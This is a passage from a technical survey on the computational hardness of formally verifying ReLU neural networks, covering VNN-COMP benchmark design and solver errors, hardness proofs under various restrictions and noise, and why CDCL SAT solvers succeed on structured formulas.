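For the larger networks, where the solver splits neurons, solver speed gives a rough limit on how many cases could have been checked. The highest rate in these experiments was about 1.23 million subproblems per second, on lsnc without clipping. At that rate, a solver could examine 123 million cases in 100 seconds, fewer than the 2²⁷ possible with 27 unstable neurons. Unless it ran faster, a solver that proves a query with 27 or more unstable neurons safe within 100 seconds must therefore have done so without enumerating every case. With 800 unstable neurons,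 full enumeration would involve about 10²⁴⁰ cases. The solvers are clearly exploiting something about these queries that the worst-case bound does not reflect.

The averages may understate the difficulty of practical queries because they cover mainly queries that the solver finished, and a query that needs 2⁴⁰ subproblems won't be among them. Fewer subproblems also do not always mean less time. On lsnc, exact clipping needed one-twelfth as many subproblems as the best version of the box method but took only 14% less time. On NN4Sys, it needed 7% fewer subproblems but took more than twice as long.

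The search gets much larger when the region grows. Zhou and colleagues also tested controllers for a drone moving in two dimensions. The solver had to prove, over a large range of physical states, that an energy-like quantity always falls and that the drone never leaves a given region. One query took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems, and a version with a larger region took 29 hours and about 1.5 billion. Without clipping, the solver did not finish either query within three days. An engineer would want these queries answered, so a population of practical queries should include them.

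### How people choose the queries

Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and many of them also build solvers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed NN4Sys, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, three of the six benchmarks in the results table. Proposers choose the networks, regions, properties and time limits. Some of these choices raise the share of queries that solvers answer, and others lower it.

| Choice | Example | Likely effect on the share answered |
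|---|---|---|
| Remove queries that a quick bound can settle | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Lowers it |
| Choose regions and thresholds that defeat a simple attack | ml4acopf, on power grids | Lowers it |
| Set a short time limit | 20 seconds in safeNLP | Lowers it |
| Train the networks to be easy to verify | CIFAR-100, part of CORA | Raises it |
| Allow only tiny changes to the input | MetaRoom | Raises it |
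| Use a smaller or simpler network than the real application | NN4Sys, an object detector called Yolo | Raises it |
| Let solver teams vote on the main track | All main-track benchmarks | Probably raises it |

For CIFAR-100, the proposers picked test images at random and then dropped those that the basic CROWN method could verify without branching. They kept some unsafe queries, about 18% of the set, to catch solvers that wrongly answer "safe". The 64.5% figure is therefore a share of the images that remained after this filter. If the filter had removed one easy image for each one it kept, for example, the share for all images would be 82%.

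But the proposers also used CROWN bounds while training these networks, which favours networks that such bounds can verify. The result may not carry over to a network of the same size trained without them. CORA includes both kinds of network. Its proposers trained networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs either normally, with interval bounds, or with a method based on sets of inputs.

Supporters of the optimistic view can fairly defend training networks with verification in mind. If the solver fails on a network, a developer who needs a guarantee can retrain it this way or choose a smaller one. The worst case in the theorem is a network that someone has built to be hard, and a cooperative developer has no reason to build one. This argument applies to people who verify their own networks, but not to an auditor who receives a finished network. It also leaves open how much accuracy the developer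 must give up.

The size of the region matters because a smaller region leaves fewer neurons unstable. In MetaRoom, where a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, α,β-CROWN answered 99 of the 100 queries. It also answered all twelve queries in the cersyve benchmark, which cover the entire state space of a control task, but those networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Queries over large regions can therefore be tractable too, though the competition has few that combine a large region with a large network.

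Simplification can also change what a proof covers. In safeNLP, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs sorts the sentence into one of two classes. The solver verifies only the classifier. A "safe" answer covers every point in a box around the numbers for some rephrasings of a sentence, but a new rephrasing might fall outside that box. The result of 1,080 out of 1,080 is valid, but it applies only to the classifier, which is much easier to verify than the whole system.

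A longer time limit can only increase the number of queries answered, but perhaps not by much. On CIFAR-100, the queries that Zhou and colleagues proved safe took about 8 seconds on average under a 100-second limit, which suggests that most queries either finish early or need far longer. The six-hour cap on each benchmark also excludes queries like the 22-hour drone proof.

The voting rule is the hardest to assess. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the solver teams vote for it. The others go to an extended track. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered 81% of the queries in the extended track (606 of 749) and 95% in the main track. Teams have a motive to vote for benchmarks that their solvers handle well. However, the extended track also contains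 unusual network types and one benchmark, Relusplitter, that its proposers deliberately made hard, so voting may explain only part of the difference.

The 2026 competition does not seem to have changed this basic arrangement. Wooding (2026) said in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the competition would broadly follow the procedures of previous editions, including a vote on the benchmarks, with results due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July.

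### Wrong "safe" answers

Answering a high share of queries is only useful if the answers are correct, and the organisers can directly check only the "unsafe" ones. When two solvers disagree, the one that answered "unsafe" must produce a valid counterexample. If no solver finds a counterexample, a wrong "safe" answer can't be distinguished from a correct one and earns the same ten points.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) can catch such errors. Its networks are trained to give wrong outputs at chosen points and correct, stable outputs almost everywhere else. An attack is unlikely to find these points, so the solver has to attempt a proof, and any "safe" answer must be wrong. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples in total, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, another widely used solver.

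The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark with 50 queries, all unsafe. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for every one. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly answered "safe" on 12 others. CORA, a solver from the Technical University of Munich that shares its name with the image benchmark, found none and wrongly answered "safe" on 18.

These wrong answers earned full marks under the main scoring rule, which accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers reran it. Because rounding differences between machines can make a genuine counterexample narrowly fail this test, Kaulen and colleagues also published scores that tolerate an error of one millionth. With that tolerance, NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark fell from 420 points to −1,500 and CORA's from 180 to −2,700. The organisers plan to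 explore using the known answers to settle such cases. The 2026 edition kept the benchmark and added a second type of network (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

The same problem affects CIFAR-100. NNV, a solver from Vanderbilt University, got the top score under the strict rule by answering "safe" on 190 of the 200 queries. The tolerant rule showed that 19 of these answers were wrong. NNV answered "safe" on all 171 queries without a known counterexample and on 19 of the 29 with one. A program that always answered "safe" would have done nearly as well. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and NNV probably used it here, since it took almost the same time on every query. So 64.5% is a better measure of complete verification on CIFAR-100 than NNV's 95%.

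These errors cast more doubt on some benchmark results than on others. Three solvers with different designs gave the same answers on all 186 ACAS Xu queries, so a shared mistake is unlikely. The risk of a mistake is greatest where only one solver can produce a proof, as for many of the NN4Sys queries.

### What a fair sample would need

A claim that typical queries are tractable needs a defined population of queries. The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to providing one, because its proposers drew its 1,080 queries at random from a larger set. α,β-CROWN solved all of them within the time limit, so we can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of the larger set. This supports typical-case tractability only for two small classifiers and one way of choosing regions.

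A similar claim about practical verification would need a sample of the queries that engineers and auditors want answered. Someone would have to collect them before running any solver on them, and include those that people normally abandon as too hard. The networks should be the ones in use, at full size, with those trained to be easier to verify in a separate group. The application should determine the input region, so that a drone controller is checked on every state the drone may reach and an image classifier on changes that a real camera would produce.

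The organisers should sample queries without favouring easy or hard ones. If they remove easy queries to save computing time, they should report how many, so that readers can add them back to the total. They should also run a random subset of the unanswered queries for several days each, to find out whether those queries need a little more time or are hopeless. They should report results for "safe" and "unsafe" answers separately, because proving that no counterexample exists is a very different task from finding one by attack.

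Finally, the sample would need a way to check the "safe" answers. Hidden counterexamples can reveal bugs in a solver, but they cannot confirm that any particular proof is correct. Kaulen and colleagues suggest, as a long-term goal, requiring every solver to output a proof that a separate program can check. If a solver needed only a few thousand subproblems, the record of its search should be short enough to check.

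## Whether hardness survives restrictions and random noise

Verification remains hard under most limits on a network's shape and under at least one model of small random changes to the weights. This suggests that the networks in the hardness proofs are not merely contrived. Verification stops being hard when few neurons are unstable, or when the network has both few inputs and few layers.

| Restriction | Worst case |
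|---|---|
| One hidden layer and one output | NP-hard |
| Only three different values for weights and biases | NP-hard |
| Four neurons in every layer, any number of layers | NP-complete |
| Two or three neurons in every layer, one input between 0 and 1 | Open |
| One neuron in every layer | Polynomial |
| One input, any number of layers | NP-hard |
| Fixed number of inputs and fixed number of layers | Polynomial |
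| k unstable neurons | At most 2^k linear programs |
| Two-level lattice network, fixed number of inputs | Polynomial |
| Output that rises with every input, over a box | One run of the network |

### Shallow, coarse and narrow networks

Sälzer and Lange proved that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLUs and outputs

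Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − S).

The first sum runs over the inputs, each between 0 and 1. The second runs over the clauses, and S is the sum of a clause's three literals. The first sum is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum is zero only if every clause is true. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange showed that verification stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias can only be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The limited precision of real computers doesn't make the problem easy either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied networks that run in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic and found verification PSPACE-complete when the property is a condition on bits. PSPACE contains every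 problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

Hardness can depend on whether the property is an upper or a lower bound on the output. Soltanalian describes a network with one input per node of a graph and two ReLUs per edge, which outputs the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes, which is NP-hard to find, so it is hard to prove that the output never rises above a threshold. But all the output weights are positive, so the function is convex and a single linear program finds its minimum, which makes it easy to prove that the output never falls below a threshold.

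In October 2026, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proved NP-completeness for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1, which leaves little hope that limiting width makes verification easy. The reductions from SAT described so far all use wide layers that grow with the formula. The new construction instead stores a whole truth assignment in one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four assignments become 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Ordinary binary would fail because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. The base-4 encoding leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, and the network's output can change gradually within that gap.

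Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, which causes the same kind of problem as the all-halves input in the first reduction. A network cannot fix this by converting every input into a valid code, because *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that any continuous function that did so would send all inputs to the same code. The construction in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* instead uses two neurons per layer to compute an error that is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. The network carries this error along while it evaluates the clauses, then combines the two results at the end. The error must be large enough to outweigh the effect of the clause layers, which can magnify small deviations by a factor of around 4^(mn).

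*Iterated Narrow Networks* also proved hardness at width four, but did so with a network that simulates a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). It concludes that the difficulty of verification grows with depth, not width. This matters for a controller that runs at every time step, because the steps act like extra layers. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system ever reaches a given region.

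The depth of these networks grows with the formula, so a large formula gives a network that is four neurons wide and very deep. The theorem shows that narrowness alone doesn't guarantee easy verification, but it has little bearing on the networks people build, because few of them have this shape.

### Few inputs and fixed depth

Controllers often have only a few inputs, which limits the number of cases. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary where its sum is zero. With d inputs, n such boundaries divide the input space into at most about n^d pieces, far fewer than 2ⁿ when d is small. Inside each piece, every neuron in the second layer receives a linear function of the inputs, so that layer cuts the piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. After h hidden layers there are at most about n^(hd) pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking a piece takes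 one linear program per output condition.

Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer in this way and runs in time polynomial in the size of the network when h and d are fixed. Fixing d alone is not enough, because they prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is unlimited. In their proof, the input is a long number, the network extracts one digit per layer, and each digit identifies a variable to set to true.

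*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* applies the same idea to two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the maximum of those minima. If the order of the linear functions' values doesn't change within a region, the network outputs the same function throughout that region. The order can change only where two functions are equal, so N functions give at most N(N − 1)/2 boundaries, and the number of regions is polynomial in N for fixed d. A lattice network can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but it may need exponentially more neurons. In that case, converting a deep network to this form only moves the work from the solver to the conversion.

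"Polynomial for a fixed parameter" can mean two different things. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × N^c, where N is the input size, f is any function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable neurons, because solving 2^k linear programs is enough. With 20 unstable neurons and a network of size 1,000, that is about a million linear programs of modest size. A bound of the form N^k is also polynomial for each fixed k, but here it would be 1,000^20, or 10^60.

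The bound for few inputs is of the second, much weaker kind, and Froese and colleagues prove that this is probably unavoidable. They show that, for every h ≥ 1, verifying networks with h hidden layers is hard for level h of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that theorists believe are not fixed-parameter tractable.

For one hidden layer, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains a clique with one node of each colour. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node of that colour. Each node has a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. For example, if two red nodes have labels 1 and 2 and two blue nodes have labels 4 and 8, the possible sums of a red and a blue label are 5, 6, 9 and 10, so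 the sum of the two inputs identifies the pair.

The network then adds up narrow spikes of height 1, each built from three ReLUs. One group of spikes peaks when an input equals a node's label, and another peaks when a sum belongs to an edge. If the only edge joins nodes 1 and 8, the output reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 8). With no edge, it would never exceed 2. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. The spikes are narrow enough that an input lying between two labels can't raise the output as though a missing edge were present.

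The number of inputs, d, equals the number of colours, so any fast method for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques fast. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can in general find a clique of k nodes in much less than about n^k time. Froese and colleagues conclude that, at any constant depth, verification takes at least n^Ω(d) time in the worst case, where Ω(d) is some constant times d. No general method can then improve on listing all the pieces by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

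### Why the polynomial bound does not explain the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so they seem to be the kind of network this theory covers. The bound on their number of pieces is 50^(6 × 5) = 50^30, or about 10^51.

Even with a more careful count, the theorem about fixed d and h cannot explain why solvers are fast on these queries. Fifty flat boundaries cut five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, and the sixth power of that number is about 2 × 10^38. A computer that handled a billion pieces per second would need more than 10^21 years, while solvers finish in about two minutes or less. Having few inputs may well help them, since some solvers split the input ranges directly.

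Part of the explanation is probably that real networks have far fewer pieces than the bound allows. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that networks with random weights have, on average, far fewer activation patterns than the maximum, which is exponential in depth. In its experiments, the number also stayed low throughout training, even on tasks where more patterns would be useful. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites work in which the pieces near a trained network's data were relatively simple.

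This is the closest thing to an average-case result about ReLU networks, but it isn't a theorem about verification. An average over random weights doesn't bound the number of linear pieces in any particular trained network, and even a number far below the maximum may be enormous when the input is an image with thousands of values. The number of pieces may also overstate a solver's work, since one good bound can rule out a huge number of them.

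### Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

Hard instances could also be common in theory but rare in practice because they are isolated, so that any small disturbance makes them easy. The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the inequalities define. It is usually fast, but researchers have built linear programs on which it takes exponential time.

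Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, a way to study how random noise affects hardness, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. They argued that worst-case analysis can be misleading because it may depend on the most contrived inputs. Average-case analysis can also mislead, since real inputs may look nothing like random ones. Smoothed analysis combines the two. An adversary chooses any instance, random noise of standard deviation σ changes its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. The result for the adversary's worst choice is the smoothed running time. In their later survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, they compare running time to a landscape of peaks that smoothing blurs. Narrow peaks, where only a few isolated inputs are slow, almost vanish, but broad peaks, where most nearby inputs are slow too, remain.

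The simplex method takes exponential time on some inputs, but adding slight random noise to those inputs makes its expected running time polynomial. According to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), Spielman and Teng's first bound for d variables, n constraints and noise of standard deviation σ was of order σ^(−30) d^55 n^86. With σ = 0.01, d = 100 and n = 1,000, that comes to about 10^428, ignoring constants. The paper itself proves a bound of order σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) for one version of the method, which comes to roughly 10^8 for the same values. The first bound explained the simplex method's success in principle, but it took more than twenty years of improvements to get close to a number of steps a computer could carry out.

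Random noise is a realistic assumption for linear programs because their numbers often come from measurements, whose last digits are unreliable. The same argument seems to apply to neural networks, since training starts from random weights and nobody intends the weights' last digits to encode anything.

Random noise can break some of the hardness constructions. In Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network, a satisfiable formula gives a maximum of exactly n/2, so noise in the weights could push the maximum to either side of the threshold. Lowering the threshold would create only a limited margin, while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. A construction that stays hard under noise needs a margin that grows too.

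### The noise theorem

Soltanalian's construction, which uses four ReLUs per clause, has such a margin. In the noise model, each weight and bias independently receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the noisy value is then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The allowed inputs and the threshold stay the same. According to the theorem, NP is contained in BPP if there is a verifier that is always correct and whose expected running time, for every starting network, is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ. This holds even if the verifier meets these conditions only for σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005.

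BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as desired. Most theorists believe that BPP does not contain NP, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The proof has four steps.

1. **A gap that grows with the formula.** The two kinds of formula in Håstad's theorem, satisfiable ones and ones in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the m clauses, give maximum outputs of m/3 and at most 3m/10. With the threshold halfway between, at 19m/60, both answers have a margin of m/60.

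2. **A bound on sensitivity.** If one parameter changes by δ, the output changes by at most cδ at every input, where c depends on the parameter's place in the network. For a weight or bias in the hidden layer, c is 2. The inputs are at most 1, the ReLU never amplifies a change, and the output weight that follows is at most 2 after clipping. For output weights, c is 1/2 or 2/3. Added over the whole network, these values come to at most 23m.

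3. **Concentration.** The average size of a standard Gaussian variable is about 0.8, so the noise moves the output by at most about 0.8 × 23m × 2^(−11) on average, which is roughly 0.009m. The margin is larger, at about 0.017m. The disturbance is also unlikely to be far above its average, because it adds up many independent contributions, and their random fluctuations grow only like the square root of m. Soltanalian proves that noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The construction copies the formula until m is at least 64, so this is less than 0.04%.

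4. **The collapse.** To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, build its network, add the noise and run the supposed fast verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. It fails to finish with probability at most 1%. Generating the noise on a real computer adds at most another 1% of error. If the verifier answers "unsafe", report that the formula is satisfiable. The total chance of error is well below 1/3, so this is a BPP algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

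Step 3 works because the margin and the disturbance both grow in proportion to m. Soltanalian compared networks with a growing margin to networks in which only one part of the formula accounted for the difference between the two answers. As the network grew to 128 times its original size, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time hardly changed with a growing margin, but fell from about 0.00115 to 0.0000085 in the other networks.

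The noise level 2^(−11) is also conservative. In simulations with σ = 0.042, about 86 times larger, noise left the answer unchanged for 69.5% of eight-clause networks and 99.1% of networks made from 128 such blocks. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically in one direction, and the share of unchanged answers no longer approached 100% as the networks grew.

A related result does not depend on whether P equals NP. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) studies a particular integer program, a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. It proves that every branch-and-bound search on this program needs at least 2ⁿ final cases for n variables, and that the search stays exponential with high probability after Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients. This is limited evidence about ReLU verification, because the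 program isn't a ReLU network and has an exponential number of inequalities, so the search is long compared with the number of variables but not with the length of the problem. The result still shows that noise can fail to help branch-and-bound, the method most complete verifiers use.

### How far the noise theorem reaches

The theorem shows that hardness does not always depend on exact coincidences between weights, so adding noise does not necessarily remove it. It does not show that noisy networks are usually hard to verify, because the adversary still chooses the network and the noise is too small to erase the formula encoded in it. Trained networks with added noise could all be easy to verify without contradicting the theorem.

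The noise also affects only the connections present in the construction. Each hidden neuron has at most three inputs, and the missing connections stay at exactly zero. If noise affected every possible connection, as it would in an ordinary dense network, the sum in step 2 would grow with the number of inputs as well as with m, and the same argument would work only for noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The argument would still rule out a running time polynomial in 1/σ, but it would not prove hardness at a fixed noise level.

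Soltanalian lists several conditions under which polynomial-time algorithms remain possible, including few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs, and margins created by training. Of these, the margins are the most relevant to the competition results and the least understood.

### What a theorem about trained networks would have to assume

A theorem that verification is easy on average would need a probability distribution over whole queries, covering the architecture, the training data and method, the size of the input region, and the property being verified.

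Random weights are the simplest choice, but they are a poor substitute for trained ones. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) prove that for most random networks whose layers get narrower towards the output, most inputs have a counterexample at a distance of the input's Euclidean length divided by √d, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of values in the input. Gradient descent finds these counterexamples. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the change is on the order of 2%.

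Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random two-layer network. Robustness queries at this scale are easy on random networks because nearly all of them are unsafe. In the competition, most queries had no known counterexample, so the solver's main work was to prove them safe, which a theorem about random weights may not address.

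The theorem would also need some property of trained networks that keeps proofs short. The simplest would be that the number of unstable neurons, k, is at most c log₂ N, where N is the network's size and c is a constant. Then 2^k is at most N^c, which is polynomial in N. But solvers have settled queries with 800 or more unstable neurons, so this assumption is too strong to explain their success.

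A more realistic assumption is that the property usually holds by a margin, and that after a few splits the error in the solver's bounds is smaller than that margin. The solver would then not need to fix the remaining neurons. Dey and colleagues set a precedent in integer programming by showing that, on certain random programs, branch and bound needs only a polynomial number of cases with good probability. The distribution of problems is part of the definition in that setting, but for neural networks someone would have to prove that gradient descent produces the necessary margins on realistic data.

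The theorem would also have to assume honest training, because under standard cryptographic assumptions someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues for the proof.

Anyone arguing that trained networks are hard to verify would also need assumptions. They would have to start from a problem believed to be hard on average, such as breaking a cipher, and then show that ordinary training tends to build instances of that problem into the weights.

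## Why SAT solvers succeed on large structured formulas

SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*). This precedent gives some reason for optimism that good engineering might also make ReLU verification practical, even though it is NP-complete too. How strongly it supports that optimism depends on why SAT solvers succeed, which researchers can so far explain less well than why they fail.

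### How clause learning works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s. It repeats the following steps.

1. **Decide.** Pick a variable that has no value yet and guess true or false.
2. **Propagate.** If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Apply this rule until nothing more follows.
3. **Hit a conflict.** If every literal of some clause is false, the current guesses cannot all be right. If there are no guesses to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.
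4. **Learn.** Trace the conflict back to its causes and add a clause that rules out that combination.
5. **Jump back.** Undo guesses until the new clause forces a value, skipping any guesses that played no part in the conflict.
6. **Restart.** From time to time, drop all the guesses but keep the learned clauses.

Take a formula with four clauses:

1. (not A or not C or D)
2. (not C or E)
3. (not A or not D or not E)
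4. (B or C)

Suppose the solver guesses that A is true and then that B is true. Neither guess forces the value of another variable. It then guesses that C is true. Clause 1 now forces D to be true and clause 2 forces E to be true, so all three literals of clause 3 are false, which is a conflict.

To learn from the conflict, the solver uses the resolution rule: from (v or w) and (not v or u), derive (w or u). It starts with clause 3 and works backwards through the forced values. Clause 2 forced E's value, and resolving clauses 3 and 2 on E gives (not A or not C or not D). Clause 1 forced D's value, and resolving this result with clause 1 on D gives (not A or not C). The solver stops because C is the only variable in this clause whose value dates from the latest guess.

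B does not appear in the learned clause, so the solver undoes its guesses for B and C and keeps its guess for A. The learned clause then forces C to be false, and clause 4 forces B to be true. If the solver next guesses that D is true, clause 3 forces E to be false and the whole formula is true.

The learned clause also keeps the solver from setting A to true and B to false, which would force C to be true by clause 4 and lead to the same conflict again. This saves little work here, but in a large formula one learned clause can rule out a huge number of assignments.

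### Resolution proofs and small formulas that stay hard

Every learned clause follows from the original formula by resolution. When the formula is unsatisfiable, the learned clauses therefore form a proof that ends in the empty clause, which has no literals and cannot be true. For example, if the formula above also contained the one-literal clauses (A) and (C), resolving (not A or not C) with (A) would give (not C), and resolving (not C) with (C) would give the empty clause.

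A CDCL solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that this holds however the solver chooses its variables, learns its clauses or times its restarts. If a family of formulas has no short resolution proofs, better heuristics for these choices will not let the solver finish quickly.

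The pigeonhole formulas are the classic example. They state that each of n + 1 pigeons sits in one of n holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. With 12 pigeons and 11 holes, the formula has 132 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole, and 738 clauses. Twelve of the clauses give every pigeon a hole, and the other 726 stop pigeons from sharing. The formula is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes, but resolution has no efficient way to count, and its shortest proofs grow exponentially with the number of holes.

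Random 3-SAT formulas are hard because they have no structure that a short proof could use. Nearly all of them are satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable and nearly none are above it, and solving times peak near that ratio. In a certain range of ratios, an unsatisfiable random formula has, with high probability, only exponentially long resolution proofs.

*Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) gives times for five solvers on small formulas, with a cutoff of 60 seconds. The formula in the first row has the clause-to-variable ratio of a random formula at the satisfiability threshold. The second is exactly the size of the pigeonhole formula with 12 pigeons, and the third is the size of a Tseitin formula on a graph with 100 nodes and 150 edges. A Tseitin formula has one variable per edge and specifies whether the number of true edges at each node must be odd or even, with these requirements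 chosen so that they cannot all be met.

| Variables | Clauses | MiniSat | CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking | CryptoMiniSat | Kissat | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 854 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 132 | 738 | over 60 | 0.009 | over 60 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
| 150 | 400 | over 60 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 10.4 | over 60 |
| 160 | 7,308 | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 |

A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. None of the five solvers could solve the last formula, which has only 160 variables, while industrial formulas thousands of times larger are often easy. Even when solving time grows exponentially, it can still be short for small formulas. In the first row, most of the solvers took about a second with 200 variables at the threshold.

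The second row probably shows a way around the resolution limit. Its solver is apparently CaDiCaL combined with the symmetry-breaking tool BreakID. Swapping two pigeons leaves the pigeonhole formula unchanged, so a solver can add clauses that fix an order among them. The symmetry justifies these clauses without a resolution derivation, so the lower bound on resolution proofs no longer applies. Similarly, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves the odd-or-even conditions in Tseitin formulas. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that uses both techniques, so the best solvers no longer rely on clause learning alone.

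### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The resolution lower bounds are theorems about one way of solving SAT. In October 2026, two AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that covered every way of solving it. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day and gives an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

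*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI's algorithm runs in about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) time for n variables, ignoring constants in the exponent and polynomial factors. This still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not settle whether P equals NP.

The refutation removes the support for every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, including Soltanalian's bound for verification, which is exponential in the number of ReLUs, and Froese and colleagues' n^Ω(d) bound for networks with d inputs. Verification is still NP-complete. The algorithm also doesn't directly give a faster verifier, because translating a network into a formula can add enough variables to cancel the speedup.

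The algorithm in OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) makes no difference to practical SAT solving. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that even its faster version is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large. CDCL solvers already did far better than exhaustive search on industrial formulas, for reasons that must lie in the formulas themselves.

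### Backdoors and treewidth

A strong backdoor is a set of variables for which, under every assignment, propagation decides the rest of the formula. If the backdoor has b variables, a solver needs to check at most 2^b cases. A weak backdoor needs only one assignment that leads propagation to a solution, so it exists only for satisfiable formulas and cannot explain fast proofs of unsatisfiability.

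*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence, including earlier findings that many satisfiable industrial formulas have weak backdoors of around 1% of their variables. In a formula with a million variables, such a backdoor would contain 10,000 variables with 2^10,000 possible assignments, and the solver would still need some way to find the right one.

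Zulkoski and colleagues also defined a type of backdoor that lets the solver learn clauses and restart while it branches only on the backdoor variables. They proved that such a backdoor can be exponentially smaller than one that allows learning but no restarts. On industrial formulas, the smallest ones they could find still contained an average of 35% of the variables.

Treewidth measures how closely a formula's graph resembles a tree. The graph has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause, and a tree has treewidth 1. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can solve SAT in polynomial time by working through the graph piece by piece. CDCL is a different algorithm, so this result does not show that low treewidth makes CDCL fast. Real formulas also tend to be easy despite having large treewidth, as Singh and colleagues note of formulas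 from bounded model checking (a method that searches for bugs within a fixed number of steps).

Zulkoski and colleagues tested how well these parameters predict the solving time of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track in 2016. They collected about 7,000 formulas. Nearly 5,000 came from a program-testing tool, and the rest were industrial formulas and hand-crafted puzzles from past competitions, plus a few random formulas. The table gives adjusted R², roughly the share of variation in the logarithm of solving time that each model accounts for. The models in rows two to five also use the numbers of variables and clauses.

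| Features in the model | Industrial | Crafted | Random | Program testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, clauses and their ratio only | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
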